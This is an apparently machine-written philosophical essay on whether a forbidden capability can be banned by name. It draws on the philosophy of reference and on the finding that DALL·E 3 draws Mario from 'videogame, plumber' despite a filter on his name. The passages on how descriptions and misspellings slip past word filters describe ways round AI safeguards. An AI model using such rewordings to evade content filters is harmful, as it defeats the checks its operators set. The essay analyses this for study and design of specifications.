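# Can a forbidden capability be specified by name when it can be reached through descriptions?

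## What it means to forbid a capability by name

Developers of AI systems and the governments that regulate them often set limits on a system by naming a forbidden substance, person, cartoon character or technique. Names are short, and most readers recognize them immediately. But users can usually ask for the same thing in other words, and a model sometimes produces it unasked. In one harmless case, OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3 blocks requests that contain the name "Mario", the plumber in Nintendo's video games. He, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* that a user who types only "videogame, plumber" still gets a picture of him.

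Whether the filter failed depends on whether OpenAI meant to forbid a certain word or pictures of a certain character. It blocked the word but not the pictures, and it is the pictures that expose a company to a copyright claim.

### Capabilities and specifications

A capability is something a model can reliably do or produce when it receives a suitable input. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines capabilities more loosely as the tasks a person or system can perform, and how well, under given conditions. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose a stricter definition, roughly that a model has the capability to do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They require reliability so that lucky successes don't count. For example, a model that picks each next fragment of text at random,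 with every fragment equally likely, has some chance of producing any text, yet it is able to do hardly anything. They allow that even one success may be a concern when the output is harmful, so the required degree of reliability varies with the capability.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) formalizes a similar idea by counting a capability as present in a model M if the average of a score m(M; q, p), taken over queries q and prompts p, is significantly above a baseline τ. The queries are different tasks of the same sort, the prompts are different ways of putting them to the model, and the average must stay above τ when the meaning of either changes slightly. If a capability is defined by an average over many wordings, no single wording is essential to it, and a filter that removes prompts containing one name leaves the scores on the other prompts unchanged. The paper also distinguishes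 latent capabilities, which the right prompt can bring out, from absent ones, which a model acquires only through further training, and blocking a word does not turn a latent capability into an absent one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, the program that generates the output, from a system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a chat interface or content filters. OpenAI's filter changes the system, and the model behind it can draw Mario as well as before. Harding and Sharadin likewise count filters among the background conditions of a test rather than as part of the model, though they regard this as largely a matter of convention. If a component stays fixed across every evaluation, they think it makes sense to treat it as part of the model. The filter could count as part of the model in this sense for members of the public who can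 use DALL·E 3 only through OpenAI's own service, since it is always in place for them. Even then, they are using a system that does not draw Mario when a prompt names him but does when a prompt describes his trade.

A specification is the statement, list, definition or trained component that sets out what a system must not do. In the Mario case, we can treat it as a list of one word. The forbidden capability is drawing a particular character, and the word names only the character, not the capability.

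### Names, descriptions and what they pick out

A name is a label that speakers attach to a thing by convention, such as "Yuri Gagarin" for a particular cosmonaut. A description picks something out by its properties, as "the first person in space" does. The thing picked out is the referent, and two expressions co-refer when they have the same referent. A description can fail to pick out exactly one thing. "The first person on Mars" has no referent yet, and "the person in space" doesn't single anyone out when several people are in orbit.

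Names depend on context too. "Mario" refers to Nintendo's plumber in a conversation about games, but it might refer to an uncle at a family dinner. Philosophers disagree about how a name gets its referent, but the definitions here require only that it has one.

### Rules on words, on definitions and on products

OpenAI could ban Mario with a rule that checks the text of each request for the string "Mario". Such a rule takes little compute to run, and two people applying it by hand would never disagree.

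A rule based on a definition states a condition and leaves a person or model to judge whether a case meets it. DALL·E has a step of this kind, in which a language model rewrites the user's request before the image model receives it. To imitate that step, He and colleagues adapted what appear to be OpenAI's own instructions, which tell the language model not to "directly / indirectly mention or describe copyrighted characters". The instructions don't list the characters, so the language model has to judge whether a man in blue overalls and a red cap is one of them. The instructions on real people are more detailed, and they treat names differently from a string match. The language model must disguise a celebrity even when the user has misspelled the name, but must leave the name alone if it will appear only as lettering in the picture.

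A rule on outputs applies to the generated image, whatever the request said. He et al. used a check of this kind to score their results, not as a safeguard. They asked the vision model GPT-4V whether an image contained any copyrighted character, and its answers matched the majority view of six human judges on 82.5% of 200 images. When the question named the specific character, agreement fell to 69%.

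The name "Mario" can appear in all of these rules. It is a string to match in a rule on words, a word that the judge must understand in a definition such as "any depiction of Mario", and the label of a visual category in a check on pictures. Reporting that a company "has banned Mario" therefore leaves out most of what a reader would want to know about the ban.

### Fixing the target and recognising it

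Part of the difficulty is that people want a specification both to settle what the rule is about and to help whoever applies the rule tell whether a given request or picture falls under it.

Harding and Sharadin explain capabilities with the example of Kevin, whose task is to separate Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. The phrase "Ming dynasty vase" specifies the target, since whether a vase is Ming depends on when somebody made it, not on Kevin's opinion. But the phrase gives him very little help in sorting the vases. If he sorts them correctly because he has memorised their labels, he will do well until somebody brings in a new one. A list of banned words works in much the same way, giving the right answer for wordings its writers thought of and no answer for others.

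Names do not always specify exactly what is forbidden either. At the time of the study by He and colleagues, the original Mickey Mouse of *Steamboat Willie*, who wears no gloves, had entered the public domain in the United States, while the familiar Mickey with white gloves had not. A filter on "Mickey Mouse" covers both, so forbidding only the protected version would require a description as well as the name. The name "Mario" seems to specify the character well enough but to be a poor guide for recognising him. One case is not enough to tell whether any name could serve both purposes.

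### Notation and a worked case

Let ref(e, c) be what the expression e refers to in context c, which includes who is writing and about what. Let B be the list of banned names, and let T be the set of things those names referred to when the rule's author wrote the list. The rule on words blocks any request that contains a name in B. The intended ban covers every expression e, in any context c, for which ref(e, c) is in T.

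The table applies this to ten requests, with "Mario" as the only member of B. The fourth column is about the picture the model would draw without a filter. Its entries for "videogame, plumber" and for the misspelled name follow the general pattern that He and colleagues observed. The other requests are invented, and their outcomes are assumptions.

| Request | Contains "Mario"? | Refers to the character? | Picture shows him? | Result of the rule on words |
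|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario jumping over a pipe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stops it, correctly |
| The plumber hero of Nintendo's best-known games | No | Yes | Yes | Under-blocking |
| Luigi's twin brother | No | Yes | Yes | Under-blocking |
| Videogame, plumber | No | No | Yes | Under-blocking |
| Marip riding a go-kart | No | Yes, to a human reader | No | Lets it through, harmlessly |
| Mario Vargas Llosa at his writing desk | Yes | No | No | Over-blocking |
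| A waiter whose badge reads "Mario" | Yes | No | No | Over-blocking |
| The street where Mario's designer grew up | Yes | Yes, in passing | No | Over-blocking |
| A plumber mending a kitchen sink | No | No | No | Lets it through, correctly |
| A cheerful new mascot for a platform game | No | No | No | Lets it through, correctly |

Under-blocking means letting the forbidden thing through, and over-blocking means stopping things that are not forbidden. The rule on words under-blocks three of the ten requests and over-blocks three, for six errors, whereas having no filter would produce only four. These proportions don't mean much, because anyone could add rows to either side. The difference in how the two kinds of error are fixed matters more. Adding "Luigi's twin brother" to B would fix one case of under-blocking but leave the request about the Peruvian novelist blocked. Deleting "Mario" from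 B would unblock the requests about the novelist and the waiter but also let through requests that name the character.

Suppose a perfect reader replaced the filter and stopped exactly those requests that refer to the character. This would come closer to the intended ban, letting the novelist and the waiter through and catching both descriptions, but it would still give three wrong results. It would stop the request for a street, which mentions Mario without asking for a picture of him. It would stop the misspelled name, which would have produced somebody else, though one might well defend that, since the user was trying to get Mario. It would also let "videogame, plumber" through. A ban on requests that refer to the character, even when applied perfectly, is not quite the same as a ban on pictures of him.

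### Five relations between a request and its target

People who discuss evaded bans tend to describe every evading request as "another way of referring to" the forbidden thing. That phrase covers at least five different relations, and a ban on the forbidden thing extends to them in different ways.

In the strict case, co-reference, two expressions refer to the same thing. "The first person in space" and "Yuri Gagarin" refer to the same man, so a list that forbids pictures of him under either expression forbids the same pictures.

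A Siamese cat is a kind of cat, so a ban on pictures of cats covers pictures of Siamese cats, but a ban on pictures of Siamese cats still allows pictures of most cats. In *CRCE*, which presents a method for removing a chosen concept from an image model, Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025) call "Siamese cat" a "coreference" of "cat", and use the same term for "The 45th President of the United States" and Donald Trump. The term suits their purpose, because a model that can no longer draw cats should be unable to draw Siamese cats too. But it doesn't show that the relation is one-way, and anyone who applied it to a ban on Siamese cats would end up removing all cats.

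The distance between two concepts inside a model also doesn't show whether one is a kind of the other. Xue and colleagues report that in CLIP, a model that represents words and images as points in a shared space, "dog" is closer to "cat" (a distance of 0.419) than to "guide dog" (0.539), although a guide dog is a dog.

A ban on drawing a character leaves it unclear how many of the character's features a picture may contain. A drawing of Mario's red cap on a hat stand is not obviously a drawing of Mario, but at some point adding the moustache, overalls and gloves makes it one. He et al. describe the legal position in similar terms, saying that distinctive features, taken as a whole, make up the character.

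A substitute is a different thing that serves the same end. A studio that needs a mascot may do as well with another cheerful character in dungarees as with Mario. In a copyright case this is a good outcome, and the rewriting instructions tell the language model to describe a specific different character. Substitutes can defeat the purpose of other bans. For example, if a school forbids one brand of energy drink because of its caffeine, pupils can keep to the rule and still get just as much caffeine from a rival brand.

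The words "videogame" and "plumber" are merely associated with Mario, meaning they tend to occur where he does. Neither word refers to him, and the two together do not describe him uniquely, because his brother Luigi is also a video game plumber.

### Why reaching the target is wider than referring to it

A request r reaches the target when it causes a model to produce the forbidden thing, that is, when out(r), the picture the model makes from r, shows a member of T. This condition does not include the function ref. What an expression refers to depends on speakers' conventions and the context, while what a model draws depends on the connections between words and images that it learned in training. The two often agree, since training data consist largely of people using words in the ordinary way, but they don't have to. He and colleagues describe a mismatch between the generality of the prompt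 and the specificity of the output. A human illustrator given the same two words would probably ask which plumber the client had in mind, or invent one.

A request can also refer to a target without reaching it. When He and colleagues changed one random letter in each name, the open model Playground v2.5 drew only 8 of the 50 characters in their study, compared with about 30 when the names were spelled correctly. A human reader would have understood many of the misspelled requests. So the requests that reach a target do not include all those that refer to it. They are still the wider set in the sense that matters for a prohibition, because they include requests in which no expression picks out the target on any theory of reference.

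People can also reach a forbidden capability by description without intending to. Someone who asks only for a plumber for their own video game may get a picture of Nintendo's Mario, and He and colleagues warn that using the picture could make that person legally liable.

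## How a name picks out what it names

A ban on pictures of Mario depends on something connecting the word "Mario" to a single character. Descriptivists hold that a name stands for a description, or a bundle of descriptions, and refers to whatever fits. Causal theorists hold that someone attached the name to a thing and other speakers passed it on. If the descriptivists are right, someone drafting a ban could replace the name with a test for the thing it names, but on the causal account there may be no such test.

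### Names as shorthand for descriptions

Gottlob Frege, a German logician, began *On Sense and Reference* (1892) with a puzzle about identity. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but "the morning star is the morning star" is trivial, while "the morning star is the evening star" was a discovery in astronomy. If a phrase contributed only its referent to the meaning of a sentence, the two sentences would mean the same thing. Frege concluded that an expression also has a sense, a way of presenting its referent. Expressions that share a referent can differ in sense, though any that share a sense must also share a referent.

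Frege held that ordinary names have senses too. In a footnote, he said one speaker might take "Aristotle" to mean the pupil of Plato and teacher of Alexander the Great, while another might take it to mean the teacher of Alexander who was born in Stagira. He thought people could tolerate such differences as long as the referent stayed the same, although a perfect language would not contain them. A rulebook that many people apply is perhaps closer to that perfect language than to conversation. Two moderators who attach different descriptions to "Mario" will agree about famous pictures of him but may disagree about unusual ones.

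In *On Denoting*, Bertrand Russell (1905) argued that a sentence containing a description, "the F is G", is true when exactly one thing is F and that thing is G, or in symbols ∃x(Fx ∧ ∀y(Fy → y = x) ∧ Gx). No part of the formula stands for a particular object, so the sentence makes sense even if nothing fits the description. For example, a rule against advertisements that show the first person on Mars makes sense today, and it will begin to apply when somebody lands there.

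Russell thought that the names we ordinarily use are abbreviated descriptions, but in a lecture on logical atomism he explained how a word used purely as a name would differ from a description. Anyone who knows English can understand "the author of Waverley" on first hearing it, because the other words in the language fix its meaning, but nobody can understand "Scott" without learning who it applies to. The same is true of a list of banned subjects. A new moderator who has never heard of Mario can apply a ban on "the plumber hero of Nintendo's best-known games", but would have to ask a colleague who "Mario" is.

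John Searle (1958), in *Proper Names*, loosened the theory by arguing that no single description has to be true of Aristotle. On his account, the name refers to whoever satisfies enough of the descriptions that speakers commonly associate with it. Searle deliberately left "enough" vague, because vagueness lets people talk about a thing without first agreeing on which features identify it. A drafter who writes these descriptions into a rule loses that convenience and has to say how many are enough.

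On any of these versions, the drafter could replace the name with descriptions. This would give the rule a test, but somebody would have to decide whose descriptions to use, because each speaker understands the ban to cover whatever satisfies the description they associate with the name. Suppose one moderator thinks of Mario as the hero in the red cap and another thinks of him as Luigi's brother. They apply the same ban while both descriptions pick out Mario, but if Nintendo gave the red cap to another hero, they would be banning different characters.

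### Kripke's objections

Saul Kripke, an American philosopher, attacked this whole family of views in three lectures at Princeton in 1970, later published as *Naming and Necessity* (1980). His modal argument concerns what might have happened. Suppose Aristotle had never taught anyone and somebody else had taught Alexander. When we describe that situation, we still use "Aristotle" for Aristotle, while "the teacher of Alexander" picks out the other man. Kripke called an expression a rigid designator if it picks out the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists. Names are rigid and most descriptions are not, though "the smallest prime number" picks out 2 in every situation.

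The distinction also applies to rules about public figures. Suppose a picture service forbids images of Ana Ruiz, the mayor of an invented town. If she had lost the election, a rule that named her would still have applied to her, but a rule about "the mayor" would have applied to her rival. Similarly, when she leaves office, the rule about the mayor starts applying to her successor instead. Either rule might be sensible, depending on whether the service wants to protect a person or an office.

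Descriptivists can fix the modal problem by adding the word "actually" to the description. "The person who actually taught Alexander" picks out Aristotle even when we are describing a situation in which he taught nobody. But this doesn't answer Kripke's epistemic argument. If "Aristotle" meant "the teacher of Alexander", then anyone who understood the name would know, without any evidence, that Aristotle, if he existed, taught Alexander. Historians learned this from evidence, and further evidence could overturn it.

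The semantic argument is about which person a name refers to when the speaker's beliefs are wrong. Most people who have heard of the logician Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagined that a man named Schmidt had done the work, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and published it as his own. If the name stood for "the man who proved incompleteness", these people would be talking about Schmidt. Kripke thought it obvious that they would be talking about Gödel and have a false belief about him.

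Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use a variation that involves no fraud. Luke has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly states that Peano proved incompleteness in 1931. When Luke repeats this to a friend, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. They also reject the natural reply that the name means "the man whom people of his time called Peano", because Luke would still have been talking about Peano even if both men's contemporaries had called them "Georg Kreisel".

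These arguments rest on judgements about cases, and people's judgements differ. Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004), in *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style*, gave versions of the Gödel story to students in New Jersey and Hong Kong, and the Hong Kong students gave the descriptivist answer more often. Critics have questioned whether the task, as worded, tested what the name refers to or what the speaker had in mind, so the result is weak evidence against Kripke. It does suggest that people applying the same rule in different countries may have different instincts about what a name in it covers.

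For prohibitions, the Gödel case seems to me to have an exact counterpart that favours Kripke.

 

A moderator might mix up the brothers and believe that Mario is the one in green. If the name stood for her description, she would be following the rule correctly by blocking pictures of Luigi. But her employer would surely say that the rule was about Mario and that she had misapplied it.

### First namings and chains of use

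Kripke called his account of naming a better picture, not a finished theory. In this picture, someone first attaches a name to a thing by pointing at it or describing it. Other people learn the name from that person and pass it on, and a later speaker refers to the thing at the start of that chain, whatever she believes about it. Mandelkern and Linzen call the single naming ceremony an idealisation, since words often have scattered and messy origins.

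Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, point to Kripke's requirement that, at each link in the chain, the person who learns a name must intend to keep the reference it had for the person she learned it from. Somebody who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this requirement and starts a new chain.

A description can help fix what a name refers to when the name is first introduced, without becoming the name's meaning. In Kripke's example, somebody might introduce "one metre" as the length of a particular stick at a particular time. The description fixes which length "one metre" refers to, but it doesn't give the meaning, because the stick could have been warmer at that time and therefore longer than one metre.

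What a rule bans can depend on whether a description only fixes a name's reference or gives its meaning. Suppose a head teacher bans "Ingredient X", which she introduces as whatever in the school lunches gives pupils a rash, and the kitchen traces the rash to a yellow dye. The next year, the supplier makes the yellow dye harmless, but a new red dye starts to cause the same rash. The ban still covers the yellow dye and misses the red one if her description only fixed the reference, but it now covers the red dye instead if the description gave the meaning. The name alone doesn't show which she intended, so she would have to specify.

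On the causal account, a name can fix the target of a ban even if everyone involved has false beliefs about that target. But a name's chain of use is part of its history, so a moderator can't see it by looking at a picture or a string of letters. In the notation of the previous section, the context c in ref(e, c) has to include the chain behind the word, because the plumber and the Peruvian novelist have identically spelled names with different chains.

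It is also easy to start a new chain of reference. A child can say "let's call him Gus", and "Gus" then refers to Nintendo's plumber among her friends, though no list of banned names contains it. Models can do the same. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state some facts. It produced "Marion Starlight", who joined the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the new name plausibly refers to Robespierre. Readers can identify him only because descriptions came with the name, so a rule that spelled out descriptions might still catch a case like this where a list of names would not.

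### Kinds, samples and experts

Hilary Putnam extended the causal account from people's names to words for substances in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). He imagined a Twin Earth exactly like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes is a different compound, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, speakers on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". As Mandelkern and Linzen retell the case, the word still referred to H₂O here and to XYZ there, because each planet's word had a history involving that planet's liquid. Roughly, something counts as water if it is the same kind of liquid as the samples around the people who use the word.

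A name for a natural kind can therefore cover the right things before anyone can reliably identify them. If a medieval guild forbade its members to sell anything but gold as gold, the rule already excluded some lumps of metal that no goldsmith of the time could have distinguished from gold, and it did not change when chemists later developed better tests.

Putnam also pointed out that most of us leave the testing to others. He said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because he used it for whatever tree experts would call an elm. If a park forbids its gardeners to cut down elms, a gardener who knows nothing about trees is under the same rule as a botanist, and he can follow it by asking one. The name picks out the same trees for everybody, but only a few people can recognise them, and the others have to be able to reach those people. This arrangement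 fails if there are no experts or if they have no common test.

### Where the chain needs help

Gareth Evans (1973), in *The Causal Theory of Names*, used the name "Madagascar" to show that an unbroken chain of speakers is not enough to fix what a name refers to. It was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood it and applied it to the island. He meant to keep the existing reference, and so did the people who learned the name from him, yet today it refers to the island. Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it, and nearly all the information we now associate with "Madagascar" comes from the island. Kripke responded that a present intention to speak of an island can override the older link.

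The names on a ban list can drift in the same way. If a company gives an old mascot's name to a new character, a filter on the name will start blocking pictures of the new character, even though the ban was meant for the old one. On Evans's account, there might also be a period when the information people associate with the name comes from both characters and the name has no definite referent.

*Language and Reality* (1987), by Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, discusses a difficulty with the act of naming called the "qua problem" (*qua* is Latin for "as"). Suppose somebody points at a tabby and introduces the word "cat". The animal is also a mammal, a pet and a tabby, so she is in causal contact with all of these. For the word to mean cats, she must have been thinking of the animal as a member of a species, or something of the sort. Devitt and Sterelny accept that this brings some description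 back in, so their theory is partly causal and partly descriptive.

Bans that work by example have the same problem. If a reviewer attaches a picture of Mario to the instruction "nothing like this", the picture could stand for Mario, for Nintendo's characters, or for moustached men in overalls. Similarly, Xue and colleagues had to choose between removing Siamese cats and removing all cats, and no number of pictures of Siamese cats could settle which to remove. A sample's hidden structure doesn't always settle what a name covers either. Putnam noted that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so a customs officer who has only a jadeite sample can't tell from its chemistry whether a ban on jade extends to nephrite.

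### Descriptions that mention the chain

Some philosophers have tried to save descriptivism by putting the causal story inside the description. On this view, which Frederick Kroon defended in *Causal Descriptivism* (1987), "Gödel" means something like "the person at the origin of the chain through which I got this name". That gives the right answer in the Schmidt case, but it also credits speakers with a theory of reference. Many people use names well without ever having thought about reference, so a defender has to say that they grasp the description implicitly. The view is also of little use to someone drafting a rule. A rule against pictures of "whoever stands at the start of the chain that leads to our word 'Mario'" would pick out the right character, but it wouldn't help a moderator tell whether a picture shows him.

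Two-dimensional semantics, which David Chalmers and Frank Jackson helped to develop, keeps both ideas by giving a term two kinds of content. Let I(v, w) be what the term picks out in a situation w, on the assumption that v is how things actually are. For "water" and Putnam's two planets, I has these values:

| Assumption about the actual world (v) | In a situation where lakes hold H₂O | In a situation where lakes hold XYZ |
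|---|---|---|
| Our lakes hold H₂O | H₂O | H₂O, which is not what fills the lakes |
| Our lakes hold XYZ | XYZ, which is not what fills the lakes | XYZ |

Each row is constant, which is what Kripke calls rigidity. The diagonal picks out the liquid in the lakes, whatever it turns out to be, and so behaves like a description. Scott Soames argues against two-dimensionalism in *Reference and Description* (2005). One worry is that the diagonal for a name like "Gödel" has to include how the speaker acquired the name, and then the theory has the same problems as causal descriptivism.

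The framework is useful for reading rules, whatever its merits as a theory of meaning. The head teacher's description of Ingredient X is a diagonal, an instruction for finding the ingredient causing the problem before anyone knows what it is. The yellow dye is the value of a row, and her rule then covers that dye in every lunch. She could write both the description and the dye into the rule and say which takes priority if the description turns out to fit a different ingredient.

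### What a capability term names

Chemical names suit Putnam's account well. Samples of caffeine share a molecular structure that chemists can test for and that stays the same whether the label says coffee, tea or cola. By contrast, "cyberattack" roughly covers attempts to damage computer systems or get into them without permission, and two cyberattacks may have no technique or program in common. The same commands may be an attack when a stranger runs them and a routine check when the owner has hired someone to run them, so examining the commands alone can't show which it is.

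Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment illustrates the contrast. If computers on Twin Earth worked on quite different principles, so that every attack on them used a mechanism unknown here, Earthlings would say that cyberattacks worked differently there, not that Twin Earth had only something superficially similar. The same holds for translating French or adding numbers, which a machine can do by any method that gets the right results.

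Putnam thought his account extended to artefacts. He argued that if pencils turned out to be living organisms, they would still be pencils, so "pencil" can't simply mean a tool of a certain sort. Stephen Schwartz (1978), in *Putnam on Artifacts*, replied that pencils have no common nature for the word to refer to, and that a newly made writing tool would be a pencil whatever the old ones had turned out to be. Schwartz's reply looks stronger for capability terms, since people group capabilities by what a system gets done. These terms still have histories and pass from speaker to speaker, but speakers mainly pass on a condition to satisfy, and lawyers and drafters can argue over its wording.

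Many capability terms combine a name with a word that needs a standard of success. In "drawing Mario", the name may get its referent from a chain of use, but that chain can't provide a standard for "drawing". Harding and Sharadin make that standard part of any test. To find out whether a model can do something, an evaluator has to choose a way of generating tasks and a condition for success, and in choosing them she decides what counts as doing it successfully. If a capability term had a hidden structure behind it, as "caffeine" does, she could hope to discover its boundary, but here she partly sets the boundary herself.

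Harding and Sharadin do consider how a model reaches its answer. A model that answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" may be adding, or it may be following an instruction to answer 57 to every question. To tell which, they suggest changing the input. If the model is adding, its answer should change when one of the numbers changes and stay the same when only the wording does. They admit that behaviour alone can't distinguish two capabilities that would produce the same outputs in all conditions, and that an evaluator might then have to examine the model's internal states. One could reserve a capability term for a particular internal process, which would make it more like a chemical name. But that wouldn't help a company that must not publish pictures of Mario, whatever process its model uses to draw him.

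The qua problem arises again when researchers introduce a capability term by pointing to a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of questions that pose similar conditions, rather than as a property of a benchmark's name. It notes that questions from one benchmark may fall into several groups, and that one group may include questions from different benchmarks. A rule against releasing models that do well on a named benchmark is therefore clear about the score but not about the capability.

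Deferring to experts helps less here than it did for elms. A botanist who corrects a gardener reports a fact about trees, but two security specialists may agree on every fact about an unauthorised but harmless scan and still disagree about whether it is a cyberattack. The rule's author then has to choose between them. Definitions by structure and by purpose handle such choices differently, as the law on controlled products shows.

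### Whether a model's own words refer

The reader of a rule may be a language model, like the one that rewrites requests for DALL·E 3. Sceptics argue that a system trained only on text has no contact with the things words stand for, so its words can't refer to them. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that Luke has no contact with Peano either, yet his words refer because they belong to a practice that leads back to Peano, and that a model's training text has the same kind of history. They don't claim to have shown that models' words refer, since that may depend on whether a model belongs to a linguistic community, or can have even a minimal intention to go along with one.

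Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a language model's words can refer to things. They argue that only a speaker's intention decides whether "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment, and that a model has only statistical relations between fragments of text. They also object to a principle from an earlier book by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, that a system's term can denote the dominant causal source of the information tied to that term in training, much as in Evans's account of "Madagascar". They say that if a famous boxer is the main source of what a model has stored under "Muhammad", the model would refer to the boxer even when giving some other Muhammad his credit score.

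Part of their argument depends on the claim that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whatever the word means. That is true of the number a model first assigns to a piece of text, but later stages of processing combine it with the surrounding words. Rhee (2026) observes in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that models can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. He proposes that a model has at most a derivative kind of reference, consisting of many relations inherited from human language and selected by context. This weakens the objection from ambiguity, but not the claim that meaning requires intentions.

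Lederman and Mahowald compare a model's output to a photocopy, which keeps the meaning of its original without the copier intending anything. But no original used "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. They think one simple explanation would be that models have beliefs and intentions, at least on the view that a system has these if they explain its behaviour well. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, suggest that an AI system could use English words to express contents that people don't have. When such a system outputs "Lucie is high risk", they argue, the English form doesn't guarantee that it means that Lucie is high risk.

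The dispute is still open. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-technology researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. It also reports Ellie Pavlick's view that researchers should settle the question by studying what models represent internally. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that adding images to the training data would still give a model only mediated access to the world. This hardly counts against the model in Mario's case, because people also know him only through pictures, games and text.

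A rule's author can leave much of this unsettled. When a person writes "do not draw Mario", the name refers through that person's use of it, whether or not the model's own words refer to anything, so the target is fixed before the model reads the rule. Being able to refer to Mario would not make the model good at applying the rule. Luke refers to Peano and would fail any test on his work, and a model could likewise refer to Mario but fail to recognise him. A model could also block exactly the right pictures even if, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold, its words mean nothing.

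It matters whether the model follows changes in how a name is used. Suppose a user explains that Gus is her name for Nintendo's plumber and then asks for a picture of Gus. The model should apply the rule as though she had written "Mario", but not if she has since given the name to her dog. Harding and Sharadin's method suggests how to check this. The decision should stay the same when "Gus" is replaced with another invented name, and it should change when the name is given to someone else.

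Cappelen and Dever's worry about alien contents also matters in practice. When a model judges that a picture breaks the rule, it might be using a category that matches the human one on every test picture but differs on others. The agreement with human judges that He and colleagues measured for GPT-4V is evidence about the pictures they used and similar ones. Asking the model to define "Mario" would add little reassurance, since it could give a good definition in English and still sort the pictures by something else.

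## Whether a prohibition holds under every description of the same thing

A ban on drawing Mario seems to cover drawing Luigi's twin brother without a second rule, because they are the same character. Logicians call this step substitution. If two expressions refer to the same thing, replacing one with the other keeps a true sentence true. This works in most sentences but fails in some, so anyone drafting a prohibition needs to know which kind theirs is.

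### Sentences that block substitution

If t = s, then replacing t with s in a sentence doesn't change the sentence's truth value. Yuri Gagarin was the first person in space, so if Gagarin was short, the first person in space was short.

The rule seems to break down in reports of what people think and want. In the Greek legend, Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, who was his mother. He didn't know that, so it sounds false to say that he wanted to marry his mother. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* gives a modern version, in which Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly but doesn't know that he is her colleague Clark Kent. Substitution would let us conclude that she believes Clark Kent can fly.

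Frege kept the rule by denying that the two names refer to the same thing in such a sentence. He held that words after "believes that" refer to their usual senses instead of their usual referents. He called this indirect reference. "Superman" and "Clark Kent" have different senses, so in a report of Lois's beliefs they refer to different things and the rule does not apply.

The American philosopher W. V. Quine described these sentences without appealing to senses. In *Reference and Modality* (1953), he called a position in a sentence referentially opaque if replacing an expression there with another for the same thing can change the sentence's truth value, and transparent if it can't. One of his examples is the painter Barbarelli, who was called Giorgione ("big George") because of his size. "Giorgione was so called because of his size" is true, but replacing "Giorgione" with "Barbarelli"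 makes it false, because the sentence is partly about the name.

Quotation is the plainest case of opacity. "'Mario' has five letters" is true, but replacing the name with another way of referring to the plumber can make the sentence false. A filter that blocks every request containing the string "Mario" applies a rule about a quoted name, so substitution doesn't extend the rule to "Luigi's twin brother". A ban on the character himself doesn't quote his name, and whether it permits substitution depends on the word "forbidden".

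### About the thing, or under a description

"Oedipus wanted to marry his mother" also has a reading on which it is true. There was a woman who was in fact his mother, and he wanted to marry her. Philosophers call this reading *de re*, Latin for "about the thing", and call the false one *de dicto*, "about what is said". The readings differ in scope. On the de re reading, the speaker uses "his mother" to pick out the woman Oedipus wanted to marry, while on the de dicto reading the description is part of what he wanted.

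A description can be ambiguous even in a sentence that doesn't involve anyone's beliefs or desires. *Reasoning about Ambiguous Definite Descriptions* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2023) uses the claim that in 2010 the pope was a native speaker of German. The claim is true if "the pope" means Benedict, who was pope in 2010, and false if it means Francis, the Argentine who was pope when the paper was written. The word "necessarily" creates a similar ambiguity. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Identity and Descriptions* uses the example of Benjamin Franklin, who was both the first US Postmaster General and the inventor of bifocals. Someone else could have been the first Postmaster General, so it isn't necessary that the first Postmaster General invented bifocals, but the man himself is necessarily who he is.

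These sentences are about other times or possibilities, where a description may fit somebody else. Prohibitions are too, since they concern what people may do as well as what they are doing.

### The standard semantics of "forbidden"

Deontic logic studies notions such as permission, prohibition and obligation. Its standard semantics selects, from all possible situations, those in which everyone follows the rules. An act is forbidden if it occurs in none of these situations, permitted if it occurs in at least one, and obligatory if it occurs in all of them. *Simple Quantified Deontic Logic* (2023) describes obligation and permission as quantifying over a subset of possible worlds.

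Suppose a raffle has two finalists, Ana and Ben, and the organisers tell their clerk, "Do not reveal the prizewinner's address." The clerk may print the runner-up's address in the newsletter. Suppose also that only two situations, a and b, are permitted. In a, the actual situation, Ana wins and the clerk prints Ben's address. In b, Ben wins and the clerk prints Ana's. Ana's family calls her "Anita".

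| Act | In a, where Ana wins | In b, where Ben wins | Forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing the address of whoever wins in that situation | Does not occur | Does not occur | Yes |
| Revealing Ana's address | Does not occur | Occurs | No |
| Revealing Anita's address | Does not occur | Occurs | No |
| Revealing Ben's address | Occurs | Does not occur | No |
| Revealing the address of the person who actually won | Does not occur | Occurs | No |

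On the reading in the first row, "forbidden" is opaque. The rule forbids revealing the prizewinner's address, and Ana is the prizewinner, but it does not follow that the rule forbids revealing Ana's address, because the clerk reveals it in b without breaking any rule.

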